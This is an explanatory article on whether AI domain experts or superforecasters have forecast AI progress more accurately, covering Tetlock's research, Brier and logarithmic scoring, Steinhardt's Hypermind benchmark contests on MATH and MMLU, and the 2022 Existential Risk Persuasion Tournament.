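# AI Experts and Superforecasters: Who Has Forecast AI More Accurately

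## Who the two groups are and how their forecasts are scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, what they will cost to build and how widely people will use them. Governments, companies and research funders routinely act on such estimates, mostly without putting numbers on them. Since 2021, several research groups have collected numerical forecasts. Many of the dates have now passed, so those forecasts can be compared with what happened.

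Domain experts build AI systems, study them or work on AI policy. Superforecasters are generalists whose past forecasts, chiefly on world politics and economics, ranked among the most accurate in scored tournaments. Comparing the two groups tests whether knowing AI makes a person better at forecasting it than a proven generalist. A researcher who trains language models may learn months before outsiders which methods are about to succeed, but few researchers ever get the years of feedback that practised forecasters have had on how confident to be. When the AI contests began, evidence from other fields appeared to favour the generalists, though that evidence was more limited than most people who cited it realised.

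### Where the generalists' reputation comes from

The psychologist Philip Tetlock started the argument with his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which he asked specialists to put probabilities on political and economic events one to five years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues summarise the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a paper written up in 2022 and 2023. Specialists struggled to forecast events in their own field better than experts from other fields did. On leader turnover, policy changes and macroeconomic indicators, they also struggled to beat base-rate extrapolation, a mechanical rule which predicts that events will keep occurring as often as they have in the past. Tetlock says the book never showed that experts do no better than chance, although many readers came away believing it did.

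Tetlock's 2005 book compared experts with outsiders he called "dilettantes". Gavin Leech went back to the book after publishing a review of the evidence with Misha Yagudin, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), and found that the dilettantes held doctorates and were forecasting outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. The 2005 result is therefore about narrow specialisation among highly educated people, not about how experts compare with talented amateurs. Nobody had yet looked for people who were good at forecasting itself.

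The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, paid for that search between 2011 and 2015. It funded five university teams to answer the kind of forecasting questions intelligence analysts face, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012, and scored the teams against each other. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) counts over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. The volunteers were not representative of the public, as 57% had postgraduate training according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by AI Impacts.

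At the end of each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them to work together in elite teams. Their scores did not drift back toward the average the following year, as they would have if these forecasters had only been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the project's paper on the method, reports high accuracy over hundreds of questions two years in a row, and Mellers and colleagues describe the same pattern year after year. The project also found that forecasters working together beat those working alone, so the later scores probably reflect teamwork as well as individual talent.

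More accurate volunteers did better on tests of reasoning, paid more attention to evidence against their own views and revised their forecasts more often. They also knew more about politics, so subject knowledge helped even in the tournaments that made generalists famous. In a later analysis, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) attribute more than half of the gain from training, teamwork and elite teams to less noise, or random scatter in people's judgements, and the rest to less bias and better information. Less noisy judgement should also help with an unfamiliar subject such as AI, although forecasters would still need to know the relevant facts.

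### How far they beat experts

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret data. The claim spread widely as proof that gifted amateurs beat experts. Leech and Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, traced it to an unpublished study by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues, though outsiders can't be certain what Ignatius had seen. The study compared the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where analysts traded contracts on events and the price served as the group's probability. The project's method was 34.7% more accurate than the market over 139 questions from 2013 and 2014.

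Part of that gap probably came from how the project combined its volunteers' forecasts. It gave more weight to volunteers with good records and then extremised the average, which means pushing it toward 0 or 1 (from 70% to 90%, say). The rationale is that when people hold different pieces of information, their combined information justifies more confidence than their average forecast suggests. The analysts' market had no such adjustment. Leech and Yagudin found that when the project's volunteers also traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts. Their follow-up for the Institute for Progress (IFP), *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), put the like-for-like advantage at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

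The winning pool also mixed thousands of regular volunteers with a few dozen superforecasters, and no separate figure exists for the superforecasters. Two executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, concede this in Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler's *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*. They defend the general conclusion by pointing out that a year later, a market made up only of superforecasters was statistically indistinguishable from the method that had beaten the analysts. This is suggestive, but it combines two comparisons from different years, and failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that there is none. It is also unclear how expert the analysts were on the questions they answered. As Christian Ruhl pointed out in the discussion under the Arb review, a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price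 of the rouble.

Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. Across 217 questions on infectious disease, experienced forecasters scored about 3% better than the experts' average, and experts who also had forecasting experience scored best. These experts had chosen to take part in forecasting, so they may have been better at it than their colleagues. A study of pandemic forecasts, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, explicitly declines to conclude that experts without forecasting practice would beat large groups of non-experts with such practice.

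Tetlock's long-range data suggest that whether specialists forecast better than others depends on the subject. In 1988 and 1997 he asked both groups which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. On a scale where zero is perfect, the specialists' average error on nuclear weapons was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. On borders, the specialists' error was 0.097 and everyone else's was 0.092, which was not a significant difference. The samples were tiny, with four nuclear specialists among 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 among 34 in 1997.

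None of this shows that experts are more accurate in general. Leech and Yagudin still suspect that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no training in probabilities. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which has run several of the comparisons on AI, is more cautious. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that ordinary people were as accurate as experts, or maybe more accurate, in some domains. It was an open question whether AI was one of those domains. In 2022 Leech and Yagudin suggested, with only 40% confidence, that expertise could help substantially in machine learning, because a person has to understand how capabilities emerge in larger models to predict them.

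### Who counts as an expert on AI

No licence or exam defines an AI expert, so each study sets its own criterion. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues used publication in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Such researchers know how current systems work, but many study one narrow problem, and their job does not require them to predict the whole field's progress or funding.

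Other studies include a wider range of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes computer scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy experts, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An economist may understand investment and adoption better than a computer scientist does, but know less about how AI systems will score next year on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. A policy analyst may be best placed to forecast regulation. Staff of AI-safety organisations, who work on preventing harm from advanced systems, think about future capabilities as part of their job, which is close to forecasting. But some of them presumably chose the work because they already expected rapid progress, so their forecasts would partly reflect who joins the field.

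Tetlock and colleagues looked for a related bias in their nuclear data, reasoning that specialists have career incentives to exaggerate the danger they study. The specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but by less than the non-specialists did. Professional interest is a reason to check forecasts for bias, but it isn't enough to assume they are biased.

The word "expert" can refer to either group. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well AI models forecast, uses "expert forecasters" to mean superforecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran in 2022, kept "domain experts" and superforecasters separate. A result about "experts" on AI applies to the people the study recruited and may not hold for another study's panel.

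Grace and colleagues themselves questioned whether AI experts can foresee AI progress at all, citing Tetlock's book. They answered that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been strikingly regular, and experts could use similar regularities in AI. But generalists can read published trend lines too, so specialists have an edge only when they know something the trend line does not show, such as that a benchmark contains faulty problems or that a new training method works.

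### From a question to a score

Only resolved questions, those that now have an answer under rules written in advance, can settle which group was closer. Tetlock and colleagues describe a "clairvoyance test", under which a person who could see the future should be able to answer a question without asking what it means. "Will AI be much better at mathematics by 2027?" fails this test, while "Will any AI system score at least 80% on this named test by 31 December 2027, according to its publisher?" comes much closer to passing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Predictions about when human-level AI will arrive remain open, so the comparison has to rest on nearer-term matters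 such as benchmark scores, costs and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model).

Forecasts take one of two forms. A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 30% chance that a model passes a test this year. A quantile forecast gives the value below which the outcome has a stated chance of falling. If someone's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for a benchmark score are 45, 60 and 80, they see a 10% chance of a score below 45, a 50% chance of one below 60 and a 90% chance of one below 80. Each form can logically be converted into the other, but people do not answer the two consistently. Grace and colleagues got different results when they asked for the probability of an event by a given year than when they asked for the year by which it reached a given probability. Two groups asked in different forms can therefore seem to disagree when they do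 not.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the forecasted events happen. If she is well calibrated, events she rates at 20% happen about one time in five, and about 80% of outcomes land between her 10% and 90% quantiles. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

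The Brier score measures overall accuracy. For a yes-or-no question it is

(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The original version of the score, which the IARPA tournaments used, adds the squared errors for both outcomes and so doubles every figure on such a question. Brier scores from different studies are comparable only after a check on which version each one used.

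The Brier score can be split into calibration and refinement, which is the error that remains when a forecaster fails to separate the events that happen from those that do not. In Tetlock's nuclear data, the specialists' score of 0.034 consisted of 0.002 for calibration and 0.032 for refinement. The non-specialists had 0.003 for calibration and 0.054 for refinement. Nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from being better at telling the countries apart, which is the kind of advantage real knowledge should give.

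The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is again better in this form. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that fails to happen gets 1.61, while one who gives it 30% gets 0.36. The score has no upper limit, and giving zero probability to an event that happens yields an infinite penalty. Tetlock and colleagues avoided this by counting zeros as 1%. This choice matters somewhat in their data because 65% of all judgements were zero. Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

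Researchers often compare groups by their median forecasts. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. If five people say 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is 19.4%, because the 60% answer raises the mean but not the median. Combining forecasts also cancels random errors, so a group's median tends to be more accurate than its typical member's forecast. Comparing two medians is therefore little help in judging whether a particular expert would beat a particular superforecaster.

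Both groups' forecasts can also be compared with mechanical rules. A group that cannot beat these rules has added little by its judgement, even if it beats the other group. The no-change rule predicts that a quantity will stay at its latest value. Trend extrapolation predicts that its recent trend will continue, but someone has to choose which trend. If a quantity went from 10 to 20 to 40 in two years, adding the latest yearly increase again gives 60, while doubling again gives 80. On a benchmark with a maximum score of 100%, either method will eventually predict an impossible score.

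### What a score rewards

In a hypothetical example, two forecasters estimate the chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of the year. Forecaster A says 10% and forecaster B says 25%.

| | A (10%) | B (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.81 | 0.5625 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
| Logarithmic score if it happens | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| Logarithmic score if it does not | 0.11 | 0.29 |

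We can learn almost nothing from one outcome about who judged better, since both thought the event unlikely. Which forecast has the better expected score depends on *p*, the frequency with which events of this kind happen. A's expected Brier score is 0.81*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*), and B's is 0.5625*p* + 0.0625(1 − *p*), so B's is better only if *p* is above 17.5%. For any pair of forecasts, this break-even point is their midpoint, because the expected Brier score of a forecast *f* is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), and the forecast nearer to *p* does better. Under the logarithmic score the break-even point is slightly lower, at about 16.6%, because that score penalizes A's low probability more heavily when the event happens.

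If A and B give these same answers to 100 questions, without trying to tell one question from another, their average scores depend on how many of the events happen. If 10 happen, A averages 0.09 and B 0.1125, so A wins. If 30 happen, A averages 0.25 and B 0.2125, so B wins. Whoever expects more change therefore scores better on a set of mostly fast-moving questions, whether or not that person has more skill. Questions about products that companies announce and then delay would likewise favour A. Adding more questions on the same subject may not help much, since a single surge in AI progress can settle dozens of them in the same direction. To separate skill from a general tendency to expect change, a researcher needs questions on which little happened as well as questions on which a lot did, and has to check whether the forecaster gave higher probabilities to the events that occurred than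 to those that did not.

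## First contests on benchmark scores, 2021 to 2023

Early contests on AI progress did not separate specialists from generalists. Between December 2018 and December 2019, the public forecasting site Metaculus and the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks the field, ran a tournament of 100 questions on AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports 2,700 predictions and an average Brier score of 0.146, with many questions still open. That is better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, but if about 18% of the events happened, a forecaster could also have scored 0.146 by giving that same probability for every yes-or-no question. The tournament pooled forecasters and AI researchers together, so its score cannot show which group was more accurate.

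In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned another set of AI questions from Metaculus. The questions also ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed only the Metaculus answers, so that project did not produce a comparison either. Prieto cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest whose first results suggested that forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred.

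### Four benchmarks on Hypermind

Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind to collect forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. His research group had helped create two of the benchmarks. The contest stayed open until the end of September 2021, and participants gave probability distributions rather than single numbers. Between 60 and 70 people took part, according to his first review, *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $80 per person per benchmark and $20 per person per question.

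MATH is a set of difficult high-school competition problems. Models have to produce the answers themselves, so guessing helps little. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions from high-school, college and professional exams in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25%, and Steinhardt put expert performance at roughly 90%. Both tests were hard for the models of 2021. Leading models later clustered in the high 80s on MMLU, as Sarma and colleagues note in their RAND review, so the benchmark was no longer useful for comparing them.

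The other two benchmarks cover vision. Something Something v2 tests how well a system recognises what is happening in short videos. The fourth benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and measures robust accuracy, the share of pictures a system still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly to fool it. Steinhardt regarded this benchmark as a measure of safety more than of capability.

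### June 2022

| Benchmark | Hypermind's central forecast | Actual score | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Hypermind's 90% intervals contained only two of the four actual scores, and the other two were far into the upper tail of its forecasts. Robustness was the only benchmark on which the forecasters predicted too high a score.

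The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. Hypermind's forecasters expected it to rise to 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt wrote at the time that the 2025 figure seemed surprisingly high. In 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. It scored 50.3%, nearly reaching the 2025 forecast three years early. Hypermind's forecasters were right to expect improvement but predicted only a small part of it, missing by 37.6 percentage points, compared with 43.4 for the no-change rule.

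Google published this result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Steinhardt later put the previous record at about 7%. If Google had announced the result a day later, the question would have resolved at about 7%, and Hypermind's forecast would have looked slightly too high. The forecasters would still have been wrong about how soon such a system would arrive, but their score would not have reflected it. MMLU is better evidence of a forecasting error because the outcome there did not depend on a single day. The model Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, above the forecast for the following June, and Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022.

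Hypermind's software may have contributed to the errors, because it limited how widely participants could spread their probabilities on some questions. Eli Lifland, a participant who published his predictions, gave a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface, and he called his MATH prediction "quite poor".

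Low pay and lack of skill don't fully explain the miss either. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Their tool didn't limit how wide the forecast could be. Minerva's 50.3% was at about their 75th percentile, so they had given a higher score only about a one-in-four chance even by 2026.

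No comparable forecasts from machine-learning researchers exist for that year. Steinhardt thought the median researcher would have done worse than Hypermind, because he had found Hypermind's numbers aggressive himself and believed he expected somewhat faster progress than most of his colleagues. He also recalled someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. His view is plausible, but it rests on one researcher's recorded surprise and some remembered conversations. Steinhardt acknowledged the gap in the evidence and invited researchers to register forecasts for the following year.

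### June 2023

On 17 July 2022, he responded to his own invitation by publishing forecasts for MATH and MMLU in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), after an hour-long exercise with his research group. Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH was already public, so forecasters in the second round had much better information about that benchmark than those in the first.

The group estimated the MATH score in several ways. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and the same pace for another year would have given 85.1%. But on other benchmarks, slower gains had usually followed a large early jump. If progress ran at 60% of its earlier pace, the score would be about 71%. The group also looked at how Minerva worked and which mistakes it made, and estimated improvements of 14 to 28 points if a large company tried. Steinhardt also allowed a 12% chance of no significant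 progress. He settled on a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus crowd was at 74%.

On MMLU he had a piece of specialist knowledge to work with. Chinchilla held the overall record at 67.5%, but Minerva was far better on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, with 75.0% against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A system that matched the better model in each area would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

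and reach 74.2% without any new idea. He added expected progress to that and arrived at a median of 82%, close to the Metaculus crowd's. Hypermind's median was only 72.5%, less than the two existing models could have achieved between them. Steinhardt remarked in the same post that this seemed too low.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median, mid-July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus median, mid-July 2022 | 74% | about 82% |
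| Steinhardt median, 17 July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Actual score, 30 June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt had put an 80% chance on a MATH score between 55% and 90%, and a 50% chance on an MMLU score between 77% and 89%, and both results fell within those ranges. In his second review, *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), he placed the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, which means he had expected a slightly higher score on MATH and a lower one on MMLU. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had.

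On MMLU, the result again fell far outside Hypermind's distribution. On MATH, the ranking depends on the scoring method. Hypermind's July median had the largest error, at 5.5 points too low, while Steinhardt's was 3.4 points too high and Metaculus's was 4.4 too high. But Steinhardt thought Hypermind's forecast was the best of the three. Its distribution was narrower and still included the result, so it put more probability near the result, which scores better when whole distributions are compared.

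In his final ranking, he put Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and then Hypermind. He could judge the two XPT groups only provisionally because their forecasts were for 2024.

### How much two scores can show

Steinhardt had seen Metaculus's MATH forecast and moved his own toward it, so their close agreement is less impressive than it looks. The crowd was also small. Metaculus's *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened on 4 July 2022 and had drawn 60 forecasters by the time it closed three years later, so probably fewer had answered when Steinhardt made his comparison 13 days in. Anyone could join, including AI researchers, and the crowd's make-up is unclear, so Metaculus's good result does not count as a win for either specialists or generalists.

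Hypermind's second-year forecasts closed on 14 August 2022, four weeks after Steinhardt had published his reasoning, including the 74.2% calculation. Its participants could have read it but apparently made little use of it. In the discussion under Steinhardt's second review, a person who had entered both the Hypermind contest and the XPT raised the possibility that some of the forecasts were old ones nobody had updated. This person also suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had led less informed forecasters to lower their forecasts. They had skipped the MMLU question themselves because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Inside information of this kind could explain some of the specialists' apparently better judgement, although nothing suggests that Steinhardt had any.

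Two answers are also far too few to measure calibration, and Steinhardt attached the caveat "N=2" to his own success. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the answer only half the time would still get both questions right a quarter of the time if the questions were independent. These questions weren't independent, because OpenAI's GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics set the MATH record. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few months later, both scores would probably have been lower, and Hypermind's low forecasts would have looked better.

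The rules also affected the size of the forecasters' errors. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also described a better way of choosing among a model's attempted solutions, which raised the score by about 10 points. That result did not count because the method had used training data the rules prohibited. If it had counted, the answer would have been nearly 80%, Steinhardt and Metaculus would have been too low instead of too high, and Hypermind would have missed by about 15 points. Steinhardt, who had his own forecast in the contest, was also responsible for settling any ambiguous case on MATH, an arrangement he admitted was "perhaps a bit sketchy."

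Because he had published his reasoning, he could check whether that had been right too. He had listed likely sources of improvement on MATH, such as better training, larger models and better prompting for step-by-step reasoning. Most of them appeared in some form, and his rough guess is that about half the gain came from GPT-4's size and more efficient training. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, and that a new system could be worse than its predecessor in one respect, as GPT-4 was in using less mathematical text for its final training. This is modest evidence that specialist knowledge helped, and it is more informative than the two scores alone, but it comes from one researcher assessing his own work.

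### What later accounts made of it

Sarma and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence on which kinds of forecaster to trust, writing that Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress "by the widest margins". That is true for MMLU in 2023 and agrees with Steinhardt's overall ranking. The claim has weaker support for MATH, where Hypermind's median was the only one of the three that was too low, but Steinhardt preferred Hypermind's distribution. The 2022 comparison included no researcher or Metaculus forecast, so it can't show whose margin was widest.

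They also say that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. Steinhardt's posts do not show this, because there was no first-year measurement to compare with. He based his impression that experts had done worse than Hypermind in 2022 on what he called informal hallway conversations. In 2023 the researchers with written forecasts were Steinhardt himself and the XPT's experts, who were different people answering under different conditions, and he thought those experts were probably overconfident about extreme outcomes. He explained the apparent reversal by suggesting that experts who bother to register a forecast may be better at forecasting, and that people think harder about a number they will be scored on. Either effect could make a group of experts look more accurate even if no individual had improved.

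The RAND review's claim that both groups systematically underestimated progress needs a similar correction. It quotes Steinhardt's remark that results fell in "the far right tail" of the predictions, but he was describing the forecasts he had commissioned for 2022. In 2023, he and the Metaculus crowd both slightly overestimated progress on MATH.

The Hypermind participants were also not superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project's sense. Steinhardt used "superforecaster" for any generalist with a strong record, and Hypermind let people sign up to compete for the prizes. When Steinhardt called Lifland a superforecaster, Lifland replied that he did not hold the official title. Hypermind's poor result on MMLU came from several dozen paid volunteers on one platform, so it cannot establish how Good Judgment's superforecasters would have done on the same questions.

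## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

Over four months between June and October 2022, AI experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on questions with early answers is linked to forecasts about the distant future (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 2025).

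The AI questions attracted so much attention because of their link to forecasts about the distant future. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Nobody can score those forecasts for decades, so people who wanted to know which group to believe looked to the questions with answers due in 2024 or 2030.

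### Who took part

In the spring of 2022, Philip Tetlock's research team posted a call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The team wanted people who had studied existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Pay would range from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. For three hours a week, the lowest payment would be $42 to $56 an hour. The team also promised a training module that had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomised trial, so experts who stayed would have some training in putting numbers on their beliefs.

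The organisers also wrote to existential-risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. To recruit superforecasters for the other half of the panel, FRI's Ezra Karger approached many of them personally and posted on a forum they share.

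The tournament included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses these numbers. The full report, which FRI released in July 2023 with the post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, lists the 80 experts by field: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate.

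The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading company and university laboratories. But the analysts looked at work history as well as publications, so an "AI expert" in the XPT could be someone who studies the dangers of AI and has never trained a model. Across all five fields, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

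In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that self-selection could have affected either group. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If both were common, the tournament understated how much the two communities disagree.

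### Four stages and three kinds of payment

Each participant first forecast alone. The organisers then grouped superforecasters with other superforecasters, and experts with experts from all the fields, and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, they merged these teams into mixed ones and asked for another revision. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, and by Karger's estimate they wrote more than five million words.

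Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants had time to learn about Minerva's record on MATH, but they could not have seen GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

The four stages complicate later comparisons of accuracy. For the near-term questions, FRI reports the final forecasts because too few people gave both an early and a late answer for it to track how forecasts changed. Karger calls this a flaw of the project. By the time they made their final forecasts, each group had spent weeks reading the other's arguments, which should have brought their forecasts closer together. The XPT therefore probably understates how differently AI experts and superforecasters would have forecast on their own.

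Paying people for accuracy was difficult because many of the questions would not resolve for decades, and no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. A few months earlier, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

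The XPT therefore paid participants for accuracy on nearer events and gave cash prizes for persuasion, which teammates awarded by voting for the most useful comments and explanations. It also rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would forecast, a method known as reciprocal scoring. If the experts' median on a question was 3%, for example, someone who had guessed 2.5% would score better than someone who had guessed 10%. Organisers can apply this method without waiting for the event, but it measures how well a person understands the other forecasters, who may all be wrong. FRI is testing whether reciprocal scoring gives an early sign of who is reliable on long-range questions.

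### The AI questions

Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. One participant counted 59 questions in all, while FRI counts 172, probably because it treats each date or variant of a question separately. The AI questions with near-term answers, or with dates that could arrive soon, included these:

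| What participants forecast | Date |
|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH | 2024 and 2030 |
| Best AI score on MMLU | 2024 and 2030 |
| Best AI score on QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) | 2024 and 2030 |
| Cost of the largest AI training run | 2024 |
| Computing power used in the largest AI training run | 2024 |
| Year an AI system wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Open; AI reached gold level in July 2025 |
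| Whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists | 2030 |
| US spending on computer research and development | 2030 |
| Share of US output from software and information services | 2030 |

By 2025, FRI had answers to 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects from bioweapons to carbon capture as well as AI.

Even before those answers arrived, there was reason to doubt that they would settle the argument about extinction. FRI found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had similar median near-term forecasts. If two people expect nearly the same benchmark score in 2024, the actual score cannot show which of them is right about 2100. Karger said in September 2024 that he expected muddled results, though he thought the experts might be more accurate on AI, which was moving quickly.

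### How much AI knowledge was in the room

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He judged the experts more competent in their fields than pundits or politicians, but perhaps not by much.

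McCluskey pointed out that he met only a small fraction of the participants. Another participant remembered a team of about a dozen people. A mixed team of that size would have started with an average of only two of the 32 AI experts, so McCluskey could easily have missed the researchers from leading laboratories. His account is good evidence that many discussions had no machine-learning specialist, but weak evidence that the whole panel had none.

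Another participant, a sceptic, made almost the same complaint about his opponents, saying that most of those worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with substantial criticism of their arguments. Two anonymous commenters questioned how participants were classified. One believed that FRI had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster. The other said they got a place despite being neither an academic nor a superforecaster, then lost interest during the first round of discussion. Nobody can check either story, and two doubtful cases out of 169 would hardly move a median.

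"Expert" also fits some of the questions better than others, since a person who studies how AI could escape human control may know little about the price of a training run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, uses the more modest terms "specialists" and "generalists" for the two groups. FRI does separate experts answering in their own field from experts answering outside it, so the climate scientists' views on AI do not count toward the AI experts' median.

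McCluskey also recalled that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed, and he admits that in 2022 he had little evidence that was easy to explain. Sceptics reminded him that earlier technologies such as the internet had raised economic growth less than enthusiasts predicted. That is a reasonable argument about AI's economic effects, but it is little help in predicting how a model will score on a mathematics test two years later.

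### Effort and fatigue

Many participants found the tournament exhausting. In the discussion under FRI's announcement, one said that an initial forecast about pandemics had taken around 90 minutes. Teammates' feedback often arrived more than a week later, by which time this participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on notes. Other people's notes were hasty and hard to follow, and most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant felt the tournament drag but continued out of commitment, belief in the project and interest in the money.

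The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would rather have spent the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. A biology expert agreed that fewer questions would have been better, and said that on AI he had just gone along with everyone else's forecasts.

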